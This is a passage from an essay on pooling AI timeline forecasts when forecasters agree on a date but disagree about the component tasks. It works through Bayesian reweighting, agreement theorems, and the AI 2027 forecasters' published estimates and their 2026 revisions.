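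Part of the gap between 5% and 48% comes from the starting probability. If each task starts at 50% and the tasks are independent, the capability starts at 25%. Dividing out the capability's starting odds raises the yes-or-no answer from 5% to 13%. The rest comes from information about the tasks that the yes-or-no question leaves out.

Easwaran and colleagues suggest choosing the level of detail the other person knows about. They imagine a hiker discussing a distant tree with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who said he couldn't tell a beech from an elm. Putnam can presumably tell a conifer from a deciduous tree, so the hiker should use his opinion on that question and ignore how he divides his probability between beech and elm. Ada and Ben have separate views about X and Y, so the four-outcome version suits them better. The yes-or-no version would be better for forecasters who extrapolated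 one trend for the whole capability and then chose task probabilities to fit.

The 48% answer still isn't reliable, because it assumes that each task starts at 50% and that Ada and Ben have no evidence in common. Starting each task at 30% would give 71%, and starting at 60% would give 36%. For people whose opinions overlap, Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each person's probabilities to a power below 1. With a power of 1/2 for each of two forecasters, the rule becomes logarithmic pooling, which gave 36% or 18% depending on the question.

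The rule can even give impossible answers when people ignore where the forecasts came from. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time, and both give heads a 60% chance. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is more than either kind of coin allows. They should instead apply the rule to the kind of coin, since that is what their evidence is about. Each is 60% sure that the coin is biased, so together they should be 69% sure, which makes the chance of heads about 62%. Similarly, if two AI forecasters both think the chance of a capability by 2030 is at most 60% even under their most optimistic theory of AI progress, their agreement shouldn't raise the forecast to 80%.

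### Agreeing on a number that shared evidence would change

Suppose Ada and Ben each roll a fair die in private and then estimate the chance that the two dice match. Both say 1/6, whatever they rolled, so they learn nothing by sharing their estimates. If they compared dice, they would know whether the chance was 0% or 100%.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) consider two ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs and then receive different information. If the two keep telling each other their probabilities and revising them, they will eventually agree. But the probability they agree on can differ from the one they would reach by sharing their information directly.

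Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that such cases are rare. With probability 1, exchanging probabilities leads in one step to the same answer as sharing the information. Fair dice hide Ada's roll only because all six faces have exactly the same chance. Suppose instead that both dice are slightly uneven, and the chances of their six faces are 16.1%, 16.3%, 16.6%, 16.8%, 17.0% and 17.2%. If Ada rolls the last face, she gives a 17.2% chance of a match, and since only that face leads to that number, Ben now knows what she rolled.

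This result doesn't show that hidden differences are rare among real forecasters, and they may well be common. For the result to hold, Ben has to know which number Ada would report after every possible roll, and Ada has to report hers exactly. If she rounds it to 17%, she could have rolled any of four faces. People who forecast AI usually give whole years or round percentages, and they rarely start from the same beliefs. If Ben and Ada were forecasting AI, he couldn't list all the evidence that might lead her to say 2035 rather than 2034.

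Two forecasters can repeat the same probability to each other and still have evidence they haven't shared. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs a conversation in which two ideal reasoners take turns giving a probability. Each says 1/4 twice, and then both move to 3/4. The repetition gives the listener information because the speaker would have said 0 or 1 in some situations the listener still thought possible. Hearing 1/4 again rules those situations out, and eventually one reasoner knows enough to change their answer.

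Agreement is a better sign of accuracy when the forecasters' pieces of evidence are substitutes. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, use the term for evidence where each piece is worth less to someone who already has the others. Two polls of the same election are a rough example. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove that for such evidence, two ideal reasoners who nearly agree are close to the forecast they would make with all their evidence combined. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) extends the idea to larger groups. If n people are within ε of consensus, measured by information about the answer, the information they haven't yet combined is at most n × ε.

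Evidence about two required tasks tends to have increasing returns. Suppose X and Y are independent and each has a 50% chance of success. The best forecast for the capability is then 25%, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875. If Ada finds out whether X will succeed, the expected score improves by 0.0625, to 0.125. If Ben also finds out about Y, it improves by another 0.125, to 0, which is twice Ada's improvement. Chen and Waggoner call evidence like this complements.

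The guarantee from Frongillo and colleagues doesn't cover complements. Even if Ada and Ben were ideal reasoners, their shared 18% could be far from what their combined evidence supports. They may therefore learn a lot by comparing their evidence about the tasks, even though they already agree about the capability.

### When the reasons contradict each other

Extremizing makes sense if the forecasters' reasons can be added together. Ada's and Ben's reasons can't be, because each is confident about the task that the other doubts. They agree that the capability will probably arrive late, but neither accepts the other's argument for why.

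The case would be different if each of them knew about only one task. Suppose Ada gives Y 20%, Ben gives X 20%, and each gives the other task 50% because they have no information about it. Both then put the capability at 10%. Their doubts are compatible, because Y can be hard for Ada's reasons while X is hard for Ben's. The multiplicative rule gives 20% for each task and 4% for the capability, which is lower than either forecast. The yes-or-no version, with a 25% starting point, gives almost the same answer, 3.6%.

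For the original Ada and Ben, those two calculations gave 48% and 13%. A large gap between the two results suggests that the forecasters' reasons conflict. In that case, the group shouldn't claim extra confidence in the shared date, because each forecaster has learned that another capable forecaster rejects their main reason for it.

Dietrich and List called agreement like this "spurious". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the economist Philippe Mongin uses the same word for a related problem with preferences. He argues against the principle that society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. He imagines a poor country, L, deciding whether to have a bridge built to a richer neighbor. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in foreign goods and people that will end the old way of life, and they would welcome that. The other group values the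 old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but the groups disagree about what it will do and about what would be good for L.

Mongin argues that an outside organization shouldn't treat this unanimous wish as a reason to pay for the bridge. A preference isn't a reason by itself, so the organization has to look at the reasons behind it, and here those reasons conflict. The conflict isn't a reason to oppose the bridge either, but the organization can only decide that the bridge is a good idea by judging which group is right.

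This argument is about preferences, so it applies to forecasts only by analogy. Forecasters want to be accurate, and a forecast can be good evidence even if the explanation behind it is wrong. If Ada's dates had been accurate for years, her 2035 forecast would deserve some weight whatever she said about Y. As with preferences, unanimity alone doesn't oblige the group to adopt the shared date, but conflicting reasons don't oblige it to choose a different one.

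Mongin makes a separate argument about probabilities, in which the reasons don't conflict. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Each person then gives the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball gives 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, an observer can work out that both drew white balls. Two is even, so the right shared forecast is 100%.

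### Agreement that comes from copying

Two forecasters may also agree because both started from the same public forecast. If Ada and Ben had each seen 2035 on Metaculus and then thought of tasks that would explain it, their agreement would add almost nothing to the Metaculus forecast. Their disagreement about the tasks makes a shared starting point more likely, because two people who worked out their dates separately from such different views would be unlikely to both arrive at 2035.

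Easwaran and colleagues show how copying inflates confidence under the multiplicative rule. If one person gives an event 80% and two others each give it 60%, all from separate evidence, multiplying the odds gives 90%. But if the two others talk first, each rises to 69%. If the first person then multiplies in both new forecasts, the result is 95%, because the evidence behind the two 60% forecasts is counted twice. Giving each new forecast half weight brings the result back to 90%.

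The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how discussion can change how much forecasters agree. The Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts work in teams for four months, with prizes for good written explanations. One question asked when there would be an AI system like the one in the Metaculus question on general AI, except that it had to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* quickly instead of building a model car. Another asked for the probability that, by certain years, the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists.

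The results come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written with the institute. The table shows how the standard deviation of people's forecasts changed during the tournament:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the AI system | Fell 38% | Rose 35% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists | Fell 42% | Rose 207% |

The superforecasters moved closer together and the AI experts moved further apart. But only nine AI experts answered the question about the date, and only five answered the one about Bostrom. In groups that small, one person can change the spread a lot. If eight people said 2045 and the ninth moved from 2060 to 2065, the standard deviation would rise by a third.

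More than 30 superforecasters answered the question about the date, so their result is less likely to depend on one person. But it doesn't show why they converged. They may have shared useful evidence, or simply moved toward their teammates or the same public figures.

Some of the explanations that Hadshar quotes rely on public forecasts. One team thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to Metaculus, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on AI timelines. Metaculus forecasters may well have read Cotra, so these sources may not be independent. The same team compared its question with a harder one on Metaculus, whose median was 2043. It reasoned that Metaculus forecasters would expect the easier system sooner, but thought they were underestimating how hard it is for one AI to do several different things. Adjusting a forecast this way is better than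 copying it, but forecasters who all adjust from 2043 still share a starting point.

Agreement didn't make the superforecasters accurate either. Their median date was 2060, which looks decades too late compared with the later Metaculus median of 2030 for the harder question.

### Telling complementary reasons from contradictory ones

A group can first check whether both forecasters' reasons could be true at once. If one forecaster says that robots lack training data and the other says that long projects need better memory, both could be right, and together their reasons support a later date than either does alone. But if the second forecaster says that simulations will soon provide all the training data robots need, the reasons conflict, and someone has to investigate the simulations before the group can combine the forecasts sensibly.

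Asking each forecaster about the other's task also helps. Ben may give Y 90% because he has studied it, or because he has never heard of a serious obstacle. If he has studied it, his 90% contradicts Ada's 20%, and the group needs to compare their evidence. If he hasn't, he may accept her doubts once he hears them, and his forecast for the capability would then fall from 18% to 4%. If Ada's 90% for X is just as uninformed, hers may fall to 4% too, since his doubts about X are compatible with hers about Y.

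Their starting points also matter. In the tournament, one team traced much of its disagreement about dates to whether people extrapolated from the last few years of AI or from about 75 years of hopes and disappointments. If Ada started from 2050 and Ben from 2028, and both now say 2035, evidence moved her date earlier and his later. Their agreement doesn't mean that they found evidence pointing the same way.

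To check for copying, the group can ask which public forecasts each person had seen and how their date would change if those forecasts moved by ten years. People may not know the answer, so collecting dates and task forecasts privately, before any discussion, is more reliable. The group can then compare later forecasts with the originals and ask what evidence changed people's minds. If Ben moved to 2035 because Ada showed him a test result, both now rely on that result, and the group should count it once.

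## How have the AI 2027 forecasters combined their estimates?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and soon surpasses people at everything. Its forecasters have published much of their working, including several people's estimates for the same component tasks. They have mostly kept each person's overall forecast separate, but since August 2026 they have combined different methods of reaching a date.

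In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the dates behind the scenario. They and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. It must also need little enough computing power that the company can run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its total. These requirements make it a somewhat harder milestone than the Automated Coder (AC).

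### A benchmark and seven gaps

The more detailed of the forecasters' two methods starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Each forecaster estimates when AI will score 1.5, roughly what the best human would score with eight hours for each task. The forecaster then estimates how long it will take to cross each of seven gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder. Each gap ends at a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps come in sequence and their durations can be added together.

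These are the median estimates, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate:

| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Files totaling more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
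| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Running 30 times as many agents as engineers, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch had the smallest estimate for the time horizon, the largest in every other row, and the latest overall forecast. This method gave a median of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the model, the forecasters settled on 2028, 2030 and 2033.

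The last row of the table is only a rough guide, because the medians of skewed estimates don't generally add up to the median of the total. Lifland's 80% range for feedback loops ran from 0.8 to 45 months, so that gap could exceed his median of 6 by years but fall short of it by only a few months. If two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months, their medians add up to 12. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72 months, and the median is 37. If the two gaps always take the same time, the totals are 2, 12 and 72, and the median is 12. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation was between these two cases, since it drew the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7.

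The simulation also assumed that AI would speed up research as it crossed the gaps, which shortens the calendar time. Lifland's median was December 2028, 44 months after publication. Without that speedup, his 42.5 months of gaps would leave about six weeks for AI to reach the RE-Bench score, but he gave only a 10% chance of that happening before September 2025.

### Why FutureSearch expected larger gaps

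Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained four of the differences. For each, he compared FutureSearch's median with the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's. Averaging their medians in this way is a simple case of pooling by task.

The estimates differed most for feedback loops, by 14 months. AI companies train their systems on feedback from human raters, from models that imitate raters, or from automatic tests. Schwarz doubted that skill at long projects with such feedback would carry over to work without it. He argued that if a project takes a person six months, the research needed to build an AI that can do it is unlikely to take much less than six months.

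FutureSearch thought companies might need to create artificial training examples for large codebases, which would be slow. It expected the price of using AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic started from an estimate of fiftyfold. For the last row, it worried most about how a team of AI agents would communicate and divide up work.

The reasons for the first two differences overlap, because a cheap way of training AI on long, hard-to-check projects would shrink both differences. The cost estimate depends on a separate trend.

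Only a little of the disagreement cancels out when the estimates are added up. FutureSearch's median is 5.3 months below Lifland's for the time horizon and 37.4 months above his in the other rows combined, a net difference of 32.1 months. Someone who saw only the totals would miss that FutureSearch was more optimistic about long tasks, but would get the direction and rough size of the disagreement right. Lifland's estimates are at least as high as Jurkovic's in every row, so none of their disagreement cancels out.

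The order of pooling would hardly have mattered either. The average total is 49.9 months whether a group averages each row before adding or averages the forecasters' totals, because durations in sequence simply add up. With medians, adding the row medians gives 40.5 months, while the median total is 42.5 months.

The table does not show that Jurkovic's 80% range for the RE-Bench date ended in November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch both used a range from September 2025 to January 2031. Schwarz nevertheless called this date a rough point of agreement among all the forecasters. The table also combines two people's estimates in the FutureSearch column, which hides any disagreement between them. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, say that FutureSearch's forecasters disagreed among themselves as well as with the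 *AI 2027* team.

### The same year from very different requirements

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, the best result in early 2025, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, but Lifland thought the AI would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's tests, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

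The published document mixes two versions of the forecast. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model and his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The appendix doesn't list the required horizon among his changes, so the horizons of 10 years and 1.5 months both go with the April medians of 2027. Jurkovic made no May forecast, so comparing his 2027 median with Lifland's 2029 median would compare two different models.

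The required horizons differ by a factor of about 80, but horizons grow by doubling, and 80 is only about six doublings. Both forecasters thought the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this would continue, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Using work time, in which a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000, the median inputs give:

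| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon | 1.5 months | 10 years |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Time needed with steady doubling | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time needed with accelerating doubling | 29 months | 37 months |

With steady doubling, Lifland's requirement takes over two years longer to reach than Jurkovic's. With accelerating doubling, it takes only eight months longer, because even an infinite number of doublings would take 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The full model also includes AI speeding up research, which shortens all these times. Lifland expected a larger speedup than Jurkovic, which would bring their dates closer still.

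The forecasters also agree less closely than their shared date of 2027 suggests. Lifland's 80% range ran to 2039 and Jurkovic's only to 2033, so Lifland's much higher requirement did make very late dates more likely.

Part of the difference comes from where each forecaster counted the difficulties of real work. Lifland thought a horizon of six months on real projects would be enough. He raised this to 10 years on METR's tests because they leave out problems such as poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were often less expert than an AI company's best engineers or less familiar with the code. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers managed a horizon of only about 90 minutes. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon on the same measure could already automate much of AI research with a little human help. In the gap method, which counts most of those difficulties separately,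 the two chose the same range for the required horizon.

In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Lifland said he had thought the trend would probably accelerate, but gave steady and accelerating doubling equal weight partly because other people disagreed with him. His estimate therefore already included some of their opinion, and a group that pooled it with theirs would count that opinion twice.

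### Criticism of the original model

Critics in 2025 objected to the accelerating curve because it reaches an infinite horizon by the end of 2028 whatever the starting horizon, since all the doublings fit into 45 months. Even with a starting horizon of a few nanoseconds, the curve would predict a superhuman coder within four years.

Lifland replies in the appendix to the forecast that the chance of acceleration depends on the starting point. Someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also think acceleration less likely. In his May revision, he made acceleration more likely at longer horizons and allowed for uncertainty about its strength. This deals with the nanosecond example, but the strength of the acceleration is still mostly a guess, and Lifland told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

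Critics also pointed out that the forecasters had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores but then entered their own date ranges, which didn't match the curve. The curve pointed to 2026. Jurkovic's range began and ended earlier than the curve's, and Lifland and FutureSearch's range was much wider. Lifland answered that the curve had informed those ranges. A broader complaint was that the model had too many inputs for so little data. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, accepted several specific mistakes. They still thought that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that a forecast should include a best guess about every factor that matters.

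The model's structure strongly affected the forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December. With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating horizons, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from smaller research speedups before the superhuman coder, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. New input values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and limited computing power for experiments each added about a year.

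The AI Futures Project says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch had all used the old method, so comparing their forecasts would not have revealed an error they shared.

The technology writer Ramez Naam later questioned the time horizons themselves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies, he argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's tests imply, and that the difference grew between June and October 2026. If he is right, Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months on METR's tests looks too low. Lifland already assumed a large difference between the tests and real work when he set his at 10 years.

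### Opposite adjustments for AC and TED-AI

The new model first estimates when AC will arrive, then how long AI will take to get from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters start from the model's results and adjust them using their own judgment.

Lifland adjusted the model's medians for the two milestones in opposite directions. With his inputs, the model's median for AC was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data could slow progress. In January 2026, he gave a median of January 2035 for TED-AI, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He expected AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy, which the model leaves out, to speed up the later stage.

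The model's median dates for AC and TED-AI were roughly five and a half years apart, and Lifland's were two and a half years apart. If Lifland's gap had been only a year and a half shorter than the model's, their TED-AI medians would have matched even though their AC medians differed by a year and a half.

The difference between Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is even closer to the pattern of Ada and Ben. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Greenblatt commented that his views were between theirs. After checking his numbers more carefully, he corrected this to say that he was close to Lifland on both milestones, but sooner on AC and later on TED-AI.

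Greenblatt therefore expected a longer stage between the two milestones than Lifland did, which their TED-AI dates alone would not show. He also said his views weren't very stable when he thought about them further. A group should probably ask forecasters again before treating differences this small as real disagreements.

### Three ways of dating AC

Until August 2026, the model estimated the date of AC from METR's time horizons. This was a weakness because nobody knows what horizon AC requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers) and the other on the leading AI company's revenue.

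In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making engineers twice as fast, an uplift of 2. He assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

In the full model, each author ran all three methods with their own inputs, gave each method a weight, and mixed the three results. This is linear pooling of overall forecasts, except that the forecasts come from three methods instead of three people. All the authors gave uplift the most weight. They then adjusted the results by judgment and published these forecasts for AC:

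| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters put their three curves side by side instead of pooling them. For April 2030, Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance and Lifland a little over 50%, even though they work together and use the same model. When a reader remarked that the two weren't getting closer on TED-AI as the date approached, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

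Halstead and Lifland disagree partly about bottlenecks. Halstead thought AC might have to wait for AI with better judgment and more trustworthy aims, even after its technical skills were good enough. If those qualities improve more slowly than technical skills, the uplift trend will slow. Lifland was again more concerned about training data and unknown mistakes in the model.

Some earlier differences may have arisen because the forecasters were forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project admits that its earlier explanations implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its authors had assumed there would be none. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible.

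### Did the three methods agree independently?

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for AC. He was struck that they agreed "independently", which made him slightly more confident in the result.

The methods are much less independent than that suggests. Each one mainly sets how capable AI must be to count as AC. All three then use the same assumptions about computing power, staff and how much AI speeds up research to estimate when AI will be that capable. The time-horizon and revenue versions also use the same estimate of present-day coding uplift as the uplift version. An error in any of these shared assumptions would move all three dates together.

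Suppose each method's date has one error shared by all three methods and a separate error of its own, each typically two years. A single method is typically wrong by about 2.8 years, and the average of the three by about 2.3. If each method's 2.8-year error were entirely separate, the average would be wrong by about 1.6. Close agreement among the three dates suggests that the separate errors are small, but it isn't evidence about the size of the shared error.

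The agreement is informative because the horizon, uplift and revenue Kokotajlo associated with AC could well have corresponded to very different levels of capability, and they didn't. Mixing three similar forecasts gives a result about as wide as each of them, so he narrowed his forecast slightly by hand. This small adjustment is reasonable, but full independence would have justified a much larger one.

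Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three methods. He says he guessed them without working out what dates they would give. The AI Futures Project accepts that its authors may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

The authors had plenty of room for judgment. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, for example, but they expected a slowdown and used median growth rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

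Kokotajlo's inputs also included some of his colleagues' opinions. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. He used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In the simple calculation, using 3.5 months instead would move AC six months earlier, to November 2027. This deference matters less for comparing the methods than for comparing the forecasters, because if Kokotajlo's date had matched Lifland's, the match would have partly reflected Lifland's own opinion.

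Kokotajlo also drew support from how well *AI 2027*'s predictions had held up. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method doesn't depend on the AI Futures Model in the same way, so it adds some independent evidence. But the grading includes estimates of how much AI speeds up research, so it shares evidence with the uplift method.

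### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, new evidence contradicted one of the shared assumptions. METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

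Kokotajlo was surprised by how much AI speeds up AI research. All three methods had taken their estimate of this speedup from the same model, so their agreement in August could not show whether it was right. METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

Kokotajlo's colleagues had not expected such a large speedup either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, deferring to Greenblatt probably made Kokotajlo's forecast worse.

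In the November update, all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish forecaster, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

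They again compared several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 speedup | February 2027 |

The last method's result depends on how much of METR's evidence the authors use. When they also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because most simulations that reach 1.7 by November grow faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

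The methods give dates that differ by more than a year, but most of the dates are in 2027. This agreement deserves the same caution as the agreement in August. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, and both that report and the automation figures describe Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR overestimated the speedup, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

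In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries some people are overreacting. Naam's more skeptical argument relies on data from OpenAI and Google, with little or none from Anthropic. An investigation like METR's at OpenAI or Google would therefore test the 2027 forecast better than another extrapolation from Anthropic's figures.

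## How should the shared date move as tasks are achieved?

METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research surprised some of the *AI 2027* forecasters more than others. News like this can change a shared forecast both because each forecaster updates and because the group learns whose forecasts to trust. When forecasters disagree about the tasks, these two effects can move the shared date in opposite directions.

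### Reweighting Ada and Ben

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's new weight is their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. Suppose the group trusts Ada and Ben equally, and AI achieves X by the end of 2030.

1. Ada gave X 90%, and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Ben gave it 20%, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.
2. These add up to 0.55, so Ada's weight is now 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 82% and Ben's is 18%.
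3. The capability now needs only Y. Ada gives Y 20% and Ben gives it 90%, so the shared forecast is 0.82 × 20% + 0.18 × 90% ≈ 33%.

This is the same 33% that the group got earlier by pooling before updating. Keeping the weights equal would give 55% and repeat the board's mistake with the anvil and balloon factories.

Suppose instead that Ada and Ben had each given both tasks about 42%, which also puts the capability at 18%. Success at X would not change their weights, because both gave it the same probability. The shared forecast would rise to 42%.

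The update is smaller for the original Ada and Ben because success at X shifts weight toward Ada, who thinks Y is hard. Ben's forecast for the capability rises from 18% to 90%, but it loses most of its weight because he was wrong about X. Ada was right about X, and her forecast rises only from 18% to 20%.

Disagreement doesn't always mute the update. If Ada were optimistic about both tasks and Ben pessimistic about both, success at X would favor the person who also expects Y:

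| Forecasts for X and Y | Shared forecast before | Chance of X | After success at X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada 90% and 20%, Ben 20% and 90% | 18% | 55% | 33% |
| Both 42% and 42% | 18% | 42% | 42% |
| Ada 90% and 90%, Ben 20% and 20% | 43% | 55% | 77% |

The last figure in each row is the shared forecast divided by the chance of X. This works because the capability can't arrive without X.

The forecasts after each possible result, weighted by probability, also have to average out to the original forecast. If AI doesn't achieve X by the end of 2030, the forecast for the capability by then falls to 0%. For the original Ada and Ben, the average is 0.55 × 33% + 0.45 × 0% = 18%. If the group expects future results to raise its forecast on average, its current forecast is too low.

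### The same update in dates

Suppose X arrives in 2028, as Ada predicted. Her date for the capability stays at 2035 because she still expects Y in that year. Ben expected X in 2035 and Y in 2028, so his date moves to 2028. With 82% weight on Ada and 18% on Ben, the average date moves only to late 2033, and the median stays at 2035. With equal weights, the average would be mid-2031.

Failure to achieve a task by a given date is also evidence. Suppose Ada gave X a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and Ben gave it 10%. If X hasn't been achieved by then, Ada's weight falls from 50% to 36%, because she gave that outcome a 50% chance and Ben gave it 90%. If Y hasn't been achieved either, and Ada had given it 10% and Ben 50%, the weights return to 50% each. Both forecasters should then move their own dates later, but the group has no new reason to prefer either of them.

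### How far trust carries over to another task

The 33% assumes that s, the chance that the same person is right about both tasks, is 100%. For other values of s, the group can divide its earlier forecasts by the 55% chance of X:

| s | Shared forecast before | After success at X |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 33% |
| 80% | 23% | 42% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% |

If s is 50%, being right about X says nothing about Y, so the group should use the plain average of 55% for Y.

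Updating with Bayes' rule also assumes that the forecasters' probabilities are well calibrated. If Ada and Ben are both overconfident, a ratio of 90 to 20 shifts too much weight to Ada after one result. A group could use the square root of the ratio instead, which would give Ada 68% of the weight rather than 82%. The square root is arbitrary, but some correction like it is sensible until the forecasters have a track record.

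### A pace of progress common to all tasks

So far, success at X has changed the forecast for Y only by changing whom the group trusts. But if AI achieves X early, progress may be faster than everyone thought, which would tend to bring Y forward too.

Suppose Ada and Ben both think that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: X by the end of 2027 | 45% | 5% |
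| Ada: Y by the end of 2030 | 35% | 5% |
| Ben: X by the end of 2027 | 9% | 1% |
| Ben: Y by the end of 2030 | 99% | 81% |

On average, Ada still gives Y a 20% chance by 2030, and Ben still gives it 90%. Then AI achieves X in 2027. Both think this was nine times as likely if progress is fast as if it isn't, so both now give fast progress a 90% chance. Ada's forecast for Y rises to 32%, and Ben's rises to 97%.

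Ada gave such an early X a 25% chance and Ben gave it 5%, so her weight rises to 83%. The shared forecast is now 43%, compared with 32% if the pace had no effect on Y. A strong enough common pace could cancel the muting entirely. A late X would lower both forecasters' estimates for Y in the same way.

A group therefore needs to know whether a surprising result came from faster progress in general or from one task being easier than expected. Results on several tasks can help the group tell which.

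### The Riemann hypothesis and earlier forecasts

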